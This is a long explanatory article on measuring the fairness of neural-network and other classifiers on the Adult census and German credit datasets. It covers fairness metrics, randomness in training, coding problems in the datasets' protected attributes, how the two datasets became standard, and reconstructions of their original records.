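# Fairness evaluation of neural networks on the Adult and German credit datasets

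## The two datasets and how a fairness test on them works

A fairness evaluation checks whether a classifier, here a program that sorts people into two classes, treats some groups differently from others. A researcher trains the classifier on part of a dataset, uses it to predict the labels in the rest, and compares the predictions for women and men, or for older and younger people. The characteristic that separates the groups is called the protected attribute, or in many papers the sensitive attribute.

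Most fairness research on programs that process tables of personal records uses a handful of public datasets. Adult is a set of US census survey records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German credit is a set of 1,000 bank loans from 1973 to 1975, and the task is to predict whether a loan is a good or a bad risk. Both are still in use, for example in *FairLint-DL* (2026), a fairness checker for code editors. A fairness test usually produces one number, a gap between two groups. That number depends on the network, but also on which records are in the test set, the random numbers drawn during training, and decisions the researcher made before training.

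### What the files contain

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi of Silicon Graphics donated Adult to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's *Adult* page (1996) lists 48,842 rows, one per person, with 14 features and the income label. Becker kept people over 16 who had an adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1 and weekly working hours above zero. The features cover age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex, capital gains and losses, weekly hours and native country. The remaining feature, "fnlwgt", is the survey weight, which many researchers delete.

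About 24% of the people earn more than $50,000. The exact share is 23.93%, or 24.78% among rows without unknown values, according to *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the original notes. A program that predicts nobody earns that much would be right about three-quarters of the time, so any reported accuracy should be compared with that baseline.

Adult has unknown values in three columns (employer type, occupation and native country), which affect 3,620 rows according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Many researchers drop those rows, which leaves 45,222. Adult comes split into 32,561 training and 16,281 test rows, and some researchers start from only the training rows. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) dropped 2,399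 incomplete rows from the training file and split the rest again. The version of Adult used in one paper can therefore be 50% larger than the version used in another.

German credit is easier to load than Adult but harder to interpret. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page (1994) lists 1,000 loans with 20 features and no missing values. The features include checking account status, the loan's duration, purpose and amount, savings, employment, housing and job. The favourable label is in the majority, unlike on Adult, with 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. A model that always predicts "good" is therefore 70% accurate.

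The columns that can serve as protected attributes differ between the files:

| | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Own column: 32,650 men, 16,192 women | Merged with marital status; the usual reading gives 690 men, 310 women |
| Race | Five categories; 86% white after cleaning | None |
| Age | 17 to 90 | 19 to 75 |
| Marital status | Seven categories | Merged with sex |
| Foreign-worker status | None; native country comes closest | Yes or no |

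Adult's relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column does not hide a married person's sex from a network. In German credit, researchers derive sex from a five-way code with entries such as "male: single" and "female: divorced/separated/married". The documentation of a corrected release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that single men share one code with women who are not single, so sex cannot be recovered. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still builds its gender groups from the five-way code.

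The labels already differ by group. Le Quy and colleagues found that the share of German credit borrowers labelled "good", called the base rate, is 57.9% for those aged 25 or under and 72.8% for those over 25. The base rate is 64.8% for women and 72.3% for men, on the usual reading of the dataset's code for sex.

### From a record to a prediction

The networks in these studies are small by current standards. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) describe a typical one in *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods. They rescale the numerical columns to a common scale and use one-hot encoding to turn each categorical column into several columns of zeros and ones. Marital status, for example, becomes seven inputs, of which exactly one is 1 for each person. With this encoding, the network has 101 inputs for Adult and 58 for German credit.

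The inputs x then pass through one or two hidden layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and usually replaces negative results with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

A final unit combines the values of the last hidden layer into a score z and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The prediction Ŷ is 1, the favourable class, when p reaches a decision threshold, commonly 0.5. Han and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, while *First-See-Then-Design* uses one hidden layer of 124 units for German credit. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, use one of 64 units, though on ACSIncome, a newer income dataset made to replace Adult.

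Training finds the weights by repeated small corrections:

1. The program draws random starting weights.
2. It shuffles the training records and cuts them into batches. Han and colleagues use batches of 1,024 records for Adult and 32 for German credit.
3. For each batch it computes the probabilities and a loss. The usual loss for one record with true label Y is −[Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the network is confident and wrong.
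4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's loss.
5. When it has used all the batches, one epoch is over. It shuffles again and repeats, for 300 epochs in Ganesh and colleagues' experiments.

Han and colleagues' network has roughly 92,000 adjustable parameters on Adult and 81,000 on German credit, where the training set holds fewer than a thousand loans. Very many settings of the parameters fit so few records about equally well, and the loss does not favor settings with a small gap between groups. Without any fairness correction, the network reaches about 85% accuracy on Adult and 75% on German credit, which is only five points better than approving everyone.

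The threshold of 0.5 is debatable for German credit. The dataset comes with a cost table in which accepting a bad borrower costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. If p is the probability that a borrower is good, accepting has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and refusing has an expected cost of p. Accepting has the lower expected cost only when p exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. At that threshold, a network approves far fewer people than at 0.5, and its gaps between groups can be quite different.

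### Four measures of a gap

Let A = 1 denote the privileged group and A = 0 the other. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper on IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, defines a privileged group as one that has historically been at a systematic advantage, and a favourable label as one that benefits the person who receives it. "Good risk" fits that definition. Researchers also treat "earns more than $50,000" as favourable, although nobody gains anything from a prediction about their income.

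Two of the four measures use only the predictions:

- Demographic parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The other two also need the true labels. A group's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of its truly favourable cases that receive the favourable prediction. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of its truly unfavourable cases that receive it anyway. With subscripts for the groups:

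- Equal opportunity difference = TPR₀ − TPR₁
- Average odds difference = ½ [(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (FPR₀ − FPR₁)]

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means equality. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty in fairness methods, gives 0.8 as the ratio's typical passing threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. Friedler and colleagues trace the ratio to one of two tests for disparate impact in US law.

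When base rates differ, fairness measures that use the true labels can give very different results from those that don't. A network that predicted every German credit label correctly would have equal opportunity and average odds differences of zero. But its demographic parity difference by age would be about −15 percentage points, and its disparate impact ratio would be 0.795, just short of the pass mark, because the labels themselves contain those gaps. Someone who regards the labels as a true record of who repaid will probably call this network fair, while someone who thinks the bank's treatment of young borrowers shaped the labels will not. Further measurement on the same dataset cannot settle that disagreement.

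Papers also use the same names for different formulas. For average odds, Bellamy and colleagues average the two signed differences, whereas Ganesh and colleagues average the absolute differences. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute differences without halving the sum, so their scale runs to 2. In their appendix, Ganesh and colleagues define "demographic parity" as one minus a ratio, whereas most papers define it as a difference. Readers have to check the formulas before comparing numbers across papers.

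### A worked example

Suppose a network has classified 200 invented loan applicants in a test set, 120 from the privileged group and 80 from the unprivileged one.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good borrowers | 80 | 40 |
| of whom approved | 64 | 28 |
| Truly bad borrowers | 40 | 40 |
| of whom approved | 8 | 12 |
| Share approved | 72/120 = 0.60 | 40/80 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 64/80 = 0.80 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
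| False positive rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The disparate impact ratio is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The equal opportunity difference is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so the network refuses 30% of good borrowers in the unprivileged group and 20% in the other group. The average odds difference is ½(−0.10 + 0.10) = 0, the value for perfect balance, even though the network makes more mistakes of both kinds in the unprivileged group, because the two gaps have opposite signs and cancel. Ganesh and colleagues average the absolute gaps instead, which gives 0.10 for the same predictions.

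Now suppose the lender approves eight more people from the unprivileged group, all of them good borrowers. Both groups then have an approval share of 0.60, so the demographic parity difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. But the unprivileged group's true positive rate rises to 36/40 = 0.90, and the equal opportunity difference changes sign, to +0.10.

Changing two of the example's 200 predictions can also change the test result. If the network in the original table refused two more applicants from the unprivileged group, that group's approval share would fall to 38/80, the ratio would drop to 0.79, and the network would fail the four-fifths rule. A test set drawn from German credit also has about 200 borrowers, and only a fifth of them are aged 25 or under.

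All four measures compare group totals, so they can miss unequal treatment of individuals. *FairLint-DL* reports a disparate impact ratio of 0.94 on German credit, well within the passing range, but its test of individual records flags nearly all of the 200 examined.

### Where chance enters, and where choice does

Chance enters a fairness test at four main points, most of which Ganesh and colleagues set out in their account of randomness in training:

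- The split, meaning the random division of the data into training and test parts. A new split changes both what the network learns from and whom the researcher tests it on. Friedler and colleagues drew ten splits of two thirds to one third. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) goes further and draws a fresh sample of 20,000 Adult records for each of 100 runs before splitting it 70 to 30.
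- The starting weights.
- The order of the training examples, which the program reshuffles at every epoch.
- Dropout, an optional technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's connections at each step of training so that it does not lean too heavily on any of them.

A random seed is a number that fixes such draws so that a run can be repeated. Often one seed controls all the draws, so changing it changes them all at once. Ganesh and colleagues kept the same split throughout and used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, which let them vary one while holding the other fixed. Fairness results can vary considerably between runs. Over ten runs with new splits and seeds, Han and colleagues' plain network had an average demographic parity gap between the sexes of 7.4 percentage points on German credit, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

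The most visible choice researchers make is which protected attribute to test. *FairContrast* (2025), which proposes a training method for neural networks, tests gender on Adult but age on German credit, so its two results differ in both attribute and dataset. Han and colleagues test two attributes on each dataset.

The researcher must then decide how to divide people into groups. Many papers reduce Adult's five race categories to white and non-white, while the 2026 paper on coherent risk measures uses White, Black and Other, in proportions of 85%, 10% and 5%. Le Quy and colleagues, following earlier work, compare people in Adult aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, which puts a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old in the same group.

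The customary age cut at 25 on German credit goes back to a 2009 analysis by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Friedler and colleagues explain that researchers adopted it because it offered the most potential for discrimination. This makes it reasonable as a hard test case but a poor guide to how large age gaps usually are. Papers also differ on where 25-year-olds belong: Friedler and colleagues count them as adults, while Le Quy and colleagues count them as young. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes its privileged group as older than 25 but gives a share of 15% for the sensitive label, compared with 19% by Le Quy and colleagues' count, probably because it included 25-year-olds in the older group.

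Differences in encoding are less visible. The graph-models paper turns Adult into 408 features, while Han and colleagues use 101. Han and colleagues leave the protected attribute out of the network's inputs, and Ganesh and colleagues include it. Such differences do not always matter. When Friedler and colleagues switched between full and two-way coding of the protected attribute for one mitigation method, its accuracy changed for some classifiers, while its disparate impact ratio changed less. But the differences add up, and Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported in earlier papers differed by as much as 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German credit. They attribute this to preprocessing and splits, though some of the spread must come from the methods themselves, several of which give up accuracy on purpose.

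Finally, a fairness test uses a cut-off to turn the model's predicted probability into a decision. Adult's label also depends on a threshold, an income of $50,000, and *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) shows that measured gaps change substantially when that threshold moves.

A researcher can account for chance by training on many splits with many seeds and reporting the average gap and its spread. Reruns don't average out the effect of a choice, because every rerun uses the same choice. G(c, r) denotes the gap that results from choices c and random draws r. With c fixed, the average of G over many draws is the gap that this combination of data, network and training tends to produce, and the spread around that average is due to chance. If the average differs when c changes, the change in c caused the difference. A bank that has already picked one trained network is concerned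 only with that network's gap among all its future applicants, so for the bank only the draw of the test set is noise.

A paper that reports a single run gives one value of G. For every result on Adult and German credit, the question is how much of that value comes from the model and how much comes from the draw or the choice.

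## How Adult and German credit became standard

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces Adult to a wish to compare learning algorithms on socially relevant data, and German credit to a study of computer-assisted lending at a regional bank in southern Germany. Both datasets had been public for more than a decade when discrimination researchers began using them in 2008 and 2009.

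### The first papers, 2008 to 2013

German credit came first. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) looked for discrimination in rules that a program extracts from past records, and tested their approach on the German credit data. They mainly warned that deleting the protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the remaining rules with outside knowledge.

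The same three researchers, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, spelled out the method in a 2010 extended version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. They illustrate the warning with invented figures for New York. Suppose that 95% of the residents of one neighbourhood are in the bad credit class and 80% of the residents are black. Even if all five good risks in every 100 residents are black, at least 75 of the 80 black residents, or 94%, are in the bad class, against 25% for the city as a whole. A rule about the neighbourhood then works as a rule about race, even though the data contain no race column.

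When a rule does mention a protected group, they measure its effect with a ratio, the extended lift. For a group A inside a wider set of people B:

extended lift = (share of A within B labelled bad) / (share of everyone in B labelled bad)

On German credit they flagged four groups in advance: women who were not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and unskilled or unemployed non-residents. Among borrowers with no known savings, about 18% had the bad label, compared with 27% of the non-single women, so the lift (the ratio of the two rates) was 1.52. Another rule covered 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their job. Only two had the bad label, and they were the only two over 52, so the lift for older people was 9.

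That lift of 9 depends on two borrowers. With a minimum of ten loans per rule, the program also produced 1.45 million rules about the flagged groups, and with a minimum of three, it produced 20 million. With so many comparisons on 1,000 loans, chance alone would produce some large ratios.

Ruggieri and colleagues also misread the label. They write of the bad class as something "assigned" to people, as if it were the bank's decision. According to Fabris and colleagues, the label records whether a borrower paid every instalment on time, and everyone in the file had already been judged creditworthy. A higher rate of bad labels in one group therefore reflects repayment, and the file contains no refused applications to examine for prejudice by the bank.

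Adult came into use a year later, as the aim changed from finding discrimination in old records to training classifiers that don't discriminate. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy sought an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a chosen attribute, and tested the idea on Adult. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Kamiran and Calders split the borrowers in German credit by age and treated younger borrowers as the disadvantaged group, whereas Ruggieri and colleagues had flagged older ones.

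Kamiran and Calders called their method massaging. A first classifier ranks the training records by how likely each is to have the favourable label. The method then switches the labels of the highest-ranked unfavourable records in the disadvantaged group, and of the same number of lowest-ranked favourable records in the other group, until both groups have the same share of favourable labels. A second classifier learns from the altered labels.

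The number of switches follows from the group sizes. If the groups have n₀ and n₁ members and their base rates differ by d, each pair of switches narrows the gap by 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, so closing it takes

M = d · n₀ · n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)

pairs. In Adult, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn more than $50,000, and equal base rates across the whole file would require about 2,105 pairs. In German credit, with 190 borrowers aged 25 or under and 810 older ones, 23 pairs are enough. The entire age gap in the German labels therefore amounts to 23 loans on each side, and a test set of 200 would contain about five of them.

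By 2013 the two files were already conventional. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, refer to their "standard datasets", which include both. Their method re-describes each person as a set of probabilities over a few prototypes, which are typical points in the data. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z grows when the two groups map to the prototypes in different proportions, L_x grows when the prototypes lose information about the person, and L_y grows when predictions made from the prototypes are wrong. The weights A set the trade-off among the three terms.

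To show that their method improved on earlier work, Zemel and colleagues programmed four variants of Kamiran and Calders's method and one other competitor, and ran all the methods on the same data. They focused on accuracy and the demographic parity gap because the earlier papers had considered both. Anyone who wanted to beat their results had a good reason to use the same datasets and measures.

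### From example to default

Five years later, German credit was teaching material. *Fairness Definitions Explained*, a 2018 software workshop paper, uses it as the single running example for the main definitions of fairness and describes it as "commonly used in fairness literature". The MPI-SWS lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* compare it to Zachary's karate club, a small friendship network on which network researchers often test their methods. A 2018 tutorial at the fairness conference FAccT used it to introduce the software toolkit themis-ml, with sex and foreign-worker status as the protected attributes.

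Toolkits built in the choices that earlier researchers had made by hand. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) includes loaders for both datasets. A single command loads the Adult records, drops the survey weight and the incomplete rows, encodes the categories, and marks each person as privileged or unprivileged. By default, the protected attributes are race and sex on Adult, and sex and age on German credit. The Adult loader groups race into White and Non-white.

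All of these defaults apply unless users override them. The German loader takes sex from the personal-status column, using a short table in AIF360's code that maps three codes to "male" and two to "female", although the column cannot reveal sex. The loader for a dataset of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls splits people at age 25 because the German loader does.

### Why these two files

Free access was an important reason Adult and German credit became standard. Anyone could download either dataset from the UCI repository, and Ruggieri and colleagues describe German credit as public domain. Other data that combine individual decisions with protected attributes are hard to get. Simson, Fabris and Kern note in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) that European data protection law bans the use of special categories of personal data, such as religion and health, which makes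 such data harder to collect and use to check algorithms for bias.

The datasets also have three properties that Fabris and colleagues consider their basic merit for fairness experiments: they come from real human processes, they encode protected attributes, and their base rates differ between groups. The different base rates make mitigation methods look useful. If men and women in Adult had equal base rates, an ordinary network would probably have a much smaller demographic parity gap, leaving little for a mitigation method to reduce. Choosing test data this way is reasonable, but because researchers selected these datasets partly for their gaps, the size of the gaps cannot indicate how common such gaps are elsewhere.

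Fabris and colleagues think the datasets probably became standard because the founding papers used them, after which researchers had clear incentives to try new problems and methods on them. They add that a familiar dataset reassures reviewers that the authors know the field's habits and did not make up the data to suit their algorithm. This explanation is plausible and fits the re-runs by Zemel and colleagues, but it is an inference from the pattern of use, since nobody in these surveys asked authors why they chose Adult.

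### How often researchers use them

Fabris and colleagues screened papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and a set of workshops. They kept those with a string such as "fair", "bias", "equal" or "parit" in the title and discarded the ones that used the word in another sense, which left 558 articles. These articles used 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article, and just nine appeared in ten or more.

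Adult led with 118 articles, followed by COMPAS with 81. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to audit a risk-scoring tool. German credit was third with 35, and Communities and Crime, a crime-prediction dataset, had 26.

Simson and colleagues returned to the same literature but kept only classification experiments on tabular data. Counting each paper-dataset pair as one experiment, they found 280 experiments in 142 papers. They also made a smaller count of papers from two 2023 conferences, FAccT and the International Conference on Machine Learning.

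| | All fairness articles, 2014 to June 2021 | Tabular classification, same period | Two conferences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the count | 558 articles | 280 experiments in 142 papers | About 64 experiments |
| Adult | 118 | 84 | 13 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 69 | 8 |
| German credit | 35 | 26 | 4 |
| Folktables (includes ACSIncome) | None | None | 10 |

Adult appears in 21% of all the fairness articles, many of which deal with images, text or rankings, but in 59% of the papers on tabular classification. German credit appears in 6% and 18%, respectively.

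In the 2023 figures, Adult's share of experiments fell from 30% to 20%, but the earlier count covered only tabular classification, while the later one covered every kind of data and task. That broader scope would lower Adult's share even if nobody had stopped using it. German credit dropped from third place to joint fifth, but its new rank is based on only four papers, and one or two more would have changed it. The clearest change is the rapid uptake of Folktables, the package that distributes ACSIncome. Simson and colleagues conclude that Folktables complements Adult but has not replaced it.

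Counts like these record only whether a paper uses a dataset, so a paper that builds its whole argument on Adult counts the same as one that adds it as a fifth dataset in an appendix. They also miss articles whose titles lack the search words. They can't show how companies test their own models, which Simson and colleagues list as a limitation because they were unable to interview practitioners. A high count is not evidence that a dataset is good or that the results obtained on it are right.

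Researchers were still using both datasets in 2026. *First-See-Then-Design*, *FairLint-DL* and the papers on graph models and coherent risk measures all date from that year and use familiar protected attributes, such as race on Adult and gender or age on German credit. Four papers are too few to estimate what share of studies still use these datasets, but they show that neither the corrected German release of 2019 nor the arrival of ACSIncome in 2021 ended their use.

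### Which attributes researchers test, and what they leave out

Simson and colleagues compared the attributes in fairness datasets with those that the law protects. They took the protected attributes from six international human rights documents, US fair lending law and EU rules on hiring, and sorted them into seven categories, including gender, race, disability and religion. None of the 36 tabular datasets in their survey records religion or belief. Three have a variable on disability or health, but no experiment used it. Socioeconomic status is recorded more often, but researchers often don't treat it as a protected attribute. One reason is that it can be what the model is meant to predict, as income is in Adult.

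Availability only partly explains which attributes are treated as protected. US fair lending law protects marital status, and both Adult and German credit record it in some form. But AIF360 treats it as an ordinary input on Adult, and on German credit it drops the column after extracting sex from it.

Many papers don't report enough for anyone to repeat the experiment. Of the 262 experiments that involved a prediction task, Simson and colleagues could not establish the target variable in 41 or the protected attributes in 23. They could not determine the input features in 98 and had to make an educated guess in another 34, about half in total. They searched the papers, their supplements and the web for source code, and found it for 108 of the 280 experiments. The missing details make it very hard to work out what caused the wide spread of published accuracies on Adult, which Han and colleagues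 attributed to preprocessing and splits.

A well-documented choice can still be wrong. Ten of the 22 German credit papers that Simson and colleagues discuss in their main text state that they extract sex or gender, which cannot be recovered from the file. Because these papers document the step, readers can at least see the problem.

Small groups tend to disappear during preprocessing. Simson and colleagues counted this only for the race column of COMPAS, which has six categories. Among 59 papers with enough detail, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged them, and one left the column unchanged. Only two groups remained in 53 papers, and none of the strategies for reducing the column kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. These figures may not hold for Adult, but AIF360's White/Non-white default for that dataset also merges Black, Asian and Native American people into one group.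 Comparing only white and non-white people can hide large differences within the second group.

Merging groups is practical because estimates for very small groups are unstable, as Simson and colleagues acknowledge, and because many methods are easier to apply to two groups than to five. They would still prefer that researchers keep the small groups and report the uncertainty, so that readers can judge how reliable each comparison is.

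Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter on the Portuguese telemarketing dataset known as Bank Marketing. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways, counting only differences in the version of the file, the protected attribute and how that attribute was grouped. For each of the seven, they trained 13 kinds of model, averaged the results over ten splits and ranked the models. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

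Rankings by predictive performance agreed fairly well across versions of the data, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by what the paper calls equalized odds difference had an average correlation of 0.04, so the fairest model under one version could be among the least fair under another. The paper's formula for this measure compares only true positive rates, which makes it the absolute equal opportunity difference. Rankings by demographic parity were steadier, which the paper attributes to its larger sample, since demographic parity uses the whole test set while a true positive rate uses only the people with a favourable label.

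Some of the disagreement may be noise, because models with similar gaps easily change rank between data splits. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who picks a "fairest" model from published results. It has not been shown in this form on Adult or German credit, but researchers also vary how they handle those datasets.

### The argument over a shared benchmark

Researchers usually defend a common dataset on the grounds that it makes results comparable. If everyone tests on Adult, a new method can be compared with ten years of older ones without rebuilding them all. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because two papers that both name Adult may have used different rows, features and groups. Half of the experiments leave the features unclear, so readers often can't tell whether two results are comparable.

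A defender of these datasets can fairly answer that this is a reporting fault that published code would fix. Han and colleagues' benchmark is this kind of fix. It runs many methods through the same preprocessing steps, which makes the old datasets more useful for comparing methods with each other.

Another objection concerns the content of the datasets. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's task contrived, because predicting whether someone's income exceeds $50,000 has little social use. German credit records real lending, but the loans are half a century old. Fabris and colleagues therefore advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world that rest on these datasets. Their caution seems right. A method's failure on Adult is still informative because the records describe real people, but success there is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a bank's loan applicants today.

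Simson and colleagues worry more about habit. The most accessible datasets determine which attributes researchers study, the resulting papers make those attributes seem like the normal ones, and later researchers study them too. On this view, continuing to use Adult mainly disadvantages people whose characteristics it does not record.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Fabris and colleagues repeat a suggestion from critics of COMPAS to use well-designed simulations, where the researcher knows exactly how the unfairness arose. But simulated data lack the one assurance the older datasets offer, that nobody built them to suit the algorithm. Fabris and colleagues also document more than two hundred other datasets and urge researchers to pick one that fits their problem, though a rarely used dataset offers few earlier results for comparison. ACSIncome has newer records but keeps the task that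 Fabris and colleagues find contrived.

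## What reconstruction of the original records shows

Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the census survey it came from. They found no problem with its sex and race columns, but the gaps measured on the dataset depend heavily on its $50,000 income threshold. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, compared German credit with German-language documentation of the same loans. Its sex column doesn't reliably distinguish men from women, because one of its codes covers both.

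### How the Adult reconstruction worked

Adult's notes give its source only as the "1994 Census database", and the Census Bureau publishes several datasets that could fit. Kohavi had also co-created a larger income dataset with better documentation. Following that lead, Ding and colleagues tried the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement, a yearly addition to the Current Population Survey. The supplement has more than 400 variables, and Adult's notes name none of them, so the team matched one column at a time:

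1. They searched the survey by keyword for variables that might be the source of an Adult column.
2. They used the survey's documentation to translate its codes into Adult's.
3. For every row in Adult, they looked for a survey record that agreed on this column and on all the columns already matched.
4. They kept the variable only if every row had an exact match.

Each added column makes the test stricter, because a single survey record must match on age, sex, occupation and every other column at once. If a variable were wrong, at least some of the 48,842 rows would probably have no matching record.

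Thirteen of the 15 columns, counting the income label, matched exactly. Native country matched after the team recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown", though they could not explain why this was necessary. The survey weight, fnlwgt, matched none of the survey's weight variables exactly. Becker had used that weight as one of his filters, which probably explains why the reconstruction has 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult.

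The match is good evidence that Adult's sex and race columns faithfully copy the survey. Fabris and colleagues add that trained, paid interviewers collected the answers and that respondents described themselves. The race categories are those of 1994, with Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one class, and Adult has no column for Hispanic origin. Income is less reliable than sex or race because people tend to under-report it in household surveys. If one group under-reports more than another, part of the gap between their income labels in Adult comes from that difference in reporting.

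### Where $50,000 falls

Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, but the reconstruction gives each person's income in dollars. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so the $50,000 threshold is far above the overall median and even further above the medians of some groups. The last column below compares a standard logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with a program that predicts nobody earns more than $50,000.

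| | Percentile of $50,000 in 1994 | Accuracy of logistic regression on Adult | Gain over predicting "no" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76th | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88th | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89th | 92.7% | 3.7 points |

The model is more accurate for Black people and women mainly because their labels are easier to guess. Ding and colleagues call this pattern atypical because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Given the overall accuracy and the share of women in Adult, accuracy for men works out to about 81%. This is the lowest of these figures, but it is almost 12 percentage points higher than the accuracy of predicting "no" for every man.

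High overall accuracy can also hide a model's failure to identify people who have the favourable label. Ding and colleagues also trained gradient boosted decision trees on the reconstructed data. The model was 86.4% accurate overall, but it identified only 46.5% of the Black people who earned more than $50,000, compared with 58.0% of the white people who did. Someone who compared these true positive rates would conclude that the model favours white people, but would conclude the opposite from comparing accuracy by race.

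The $50,000 threshold also splits the income distribution at a different point in later data. ACSIncome kept the threshold, but in its 2018 records it falls at about the 63rd percentile.

### What happens when the line moves

Ding and colleagues used the exact incomes to build a series of datasets with the same people and features but different income thresholds, from $6,000 to $70,000. They trained on 32,094 people and tested on 13,755. That is 3,682 fewer people than in the full reconstruction, which is close to the number of incomplete rows in Adult, so they probably dropped people with unknown values.

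Their classifier was again gradient boosted trees rather than a neural network. Such a model adds up the outputs of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This one had five trees, each up to five levels deep. Accuracy, demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference all changed substantially with the threshold.

Some of that movement is in the labels before any training. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of the unprivileged and privileged groups with incomes of t or less. The difference between their base rates is then

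D(t) = [1 − F₀(t)] − [1 − F₁(t)] = F₁(t) − F₀(t)

At $50,000, the only threshold in Adult, D(t) for women and men is 0.696 − 0.891, or about −0.20. D(t) shrinks towards zero at both ends of the income range, because almost everyone is above a threshold near zero and almost nobody is above a very high one. The ratio of the two base rates approaches 1 at the low end but may keep falling at the high end, where both shares are tiny and one is a small fraction of the other.

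The team then applied three mitigation methods to the trees at each threshold:

- Zemel and colleagues' fair representations, which change the data before training.
- A method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that builds the fairness constraint into training.
- A method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that adjusts the finished model's predictions by group.

Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more with an income threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method tested only on Adult can therefore appear to lose less accuracy than it would at a threshold closer to the middle of the income distribution. When Agarwal and colleagues' method enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had the favourable label that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity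 became very wide, and comparing the methods on that measure was of little use.

The team tuned the fair-representation method's settings at the $50,000 threshold, and those settings may suit other thresholds less well, so some of that method's changes could come from the tuning. Agarwal and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem because it ran with its default settings throughout. The experiment also used one random split and one type of model, so the exact curves may not carry over to neural networks, but the shift in base rates will, because it is a property of the labels.

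With the reconstruction, researchers can vary the threshold, as they can vary the state in ACSIncome.

### What the German codes stand for

Grömping published the correction in 2019 as a report of Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin. The corrected file is called the South German Credit dataset. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it draws on a copy of the data on the same loans at LMU Munich and on several other German-language sources.

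Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a description of the data for statistics students, reproduces the German code table from the Munich archive. It explains that the numbers in the categorical columns are points based on the judgement of experienced loan officers. For example, a borrower with no current account at the bank gets 1 point, and one with at least 200 marks or a regular salary account gets 4. Two kinds of borrower share one code for sex and marital status, probably because the loan officers gave them the same score.

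The German table also lists the percentage of good and bad loans in each category, including separate percentages for the two groups that share code 2. Multiplying these by the 700 good and 300 bad loans gives the number of people in each group:

| Code | Label in the old UCI table | Category in the German table | People | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men, divorced or separated | Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 60% |
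| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | Men, single | 204 | 63% |
| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | Women, divorced, separated or married | 106 | 68% |
| 3 | Men, single | Men, married or widowed | 548 | 73% |
| 4 | Men, married or widowed | Women, single | 92 | 73% |
| 5 | Women, single | Not used | 0 | |

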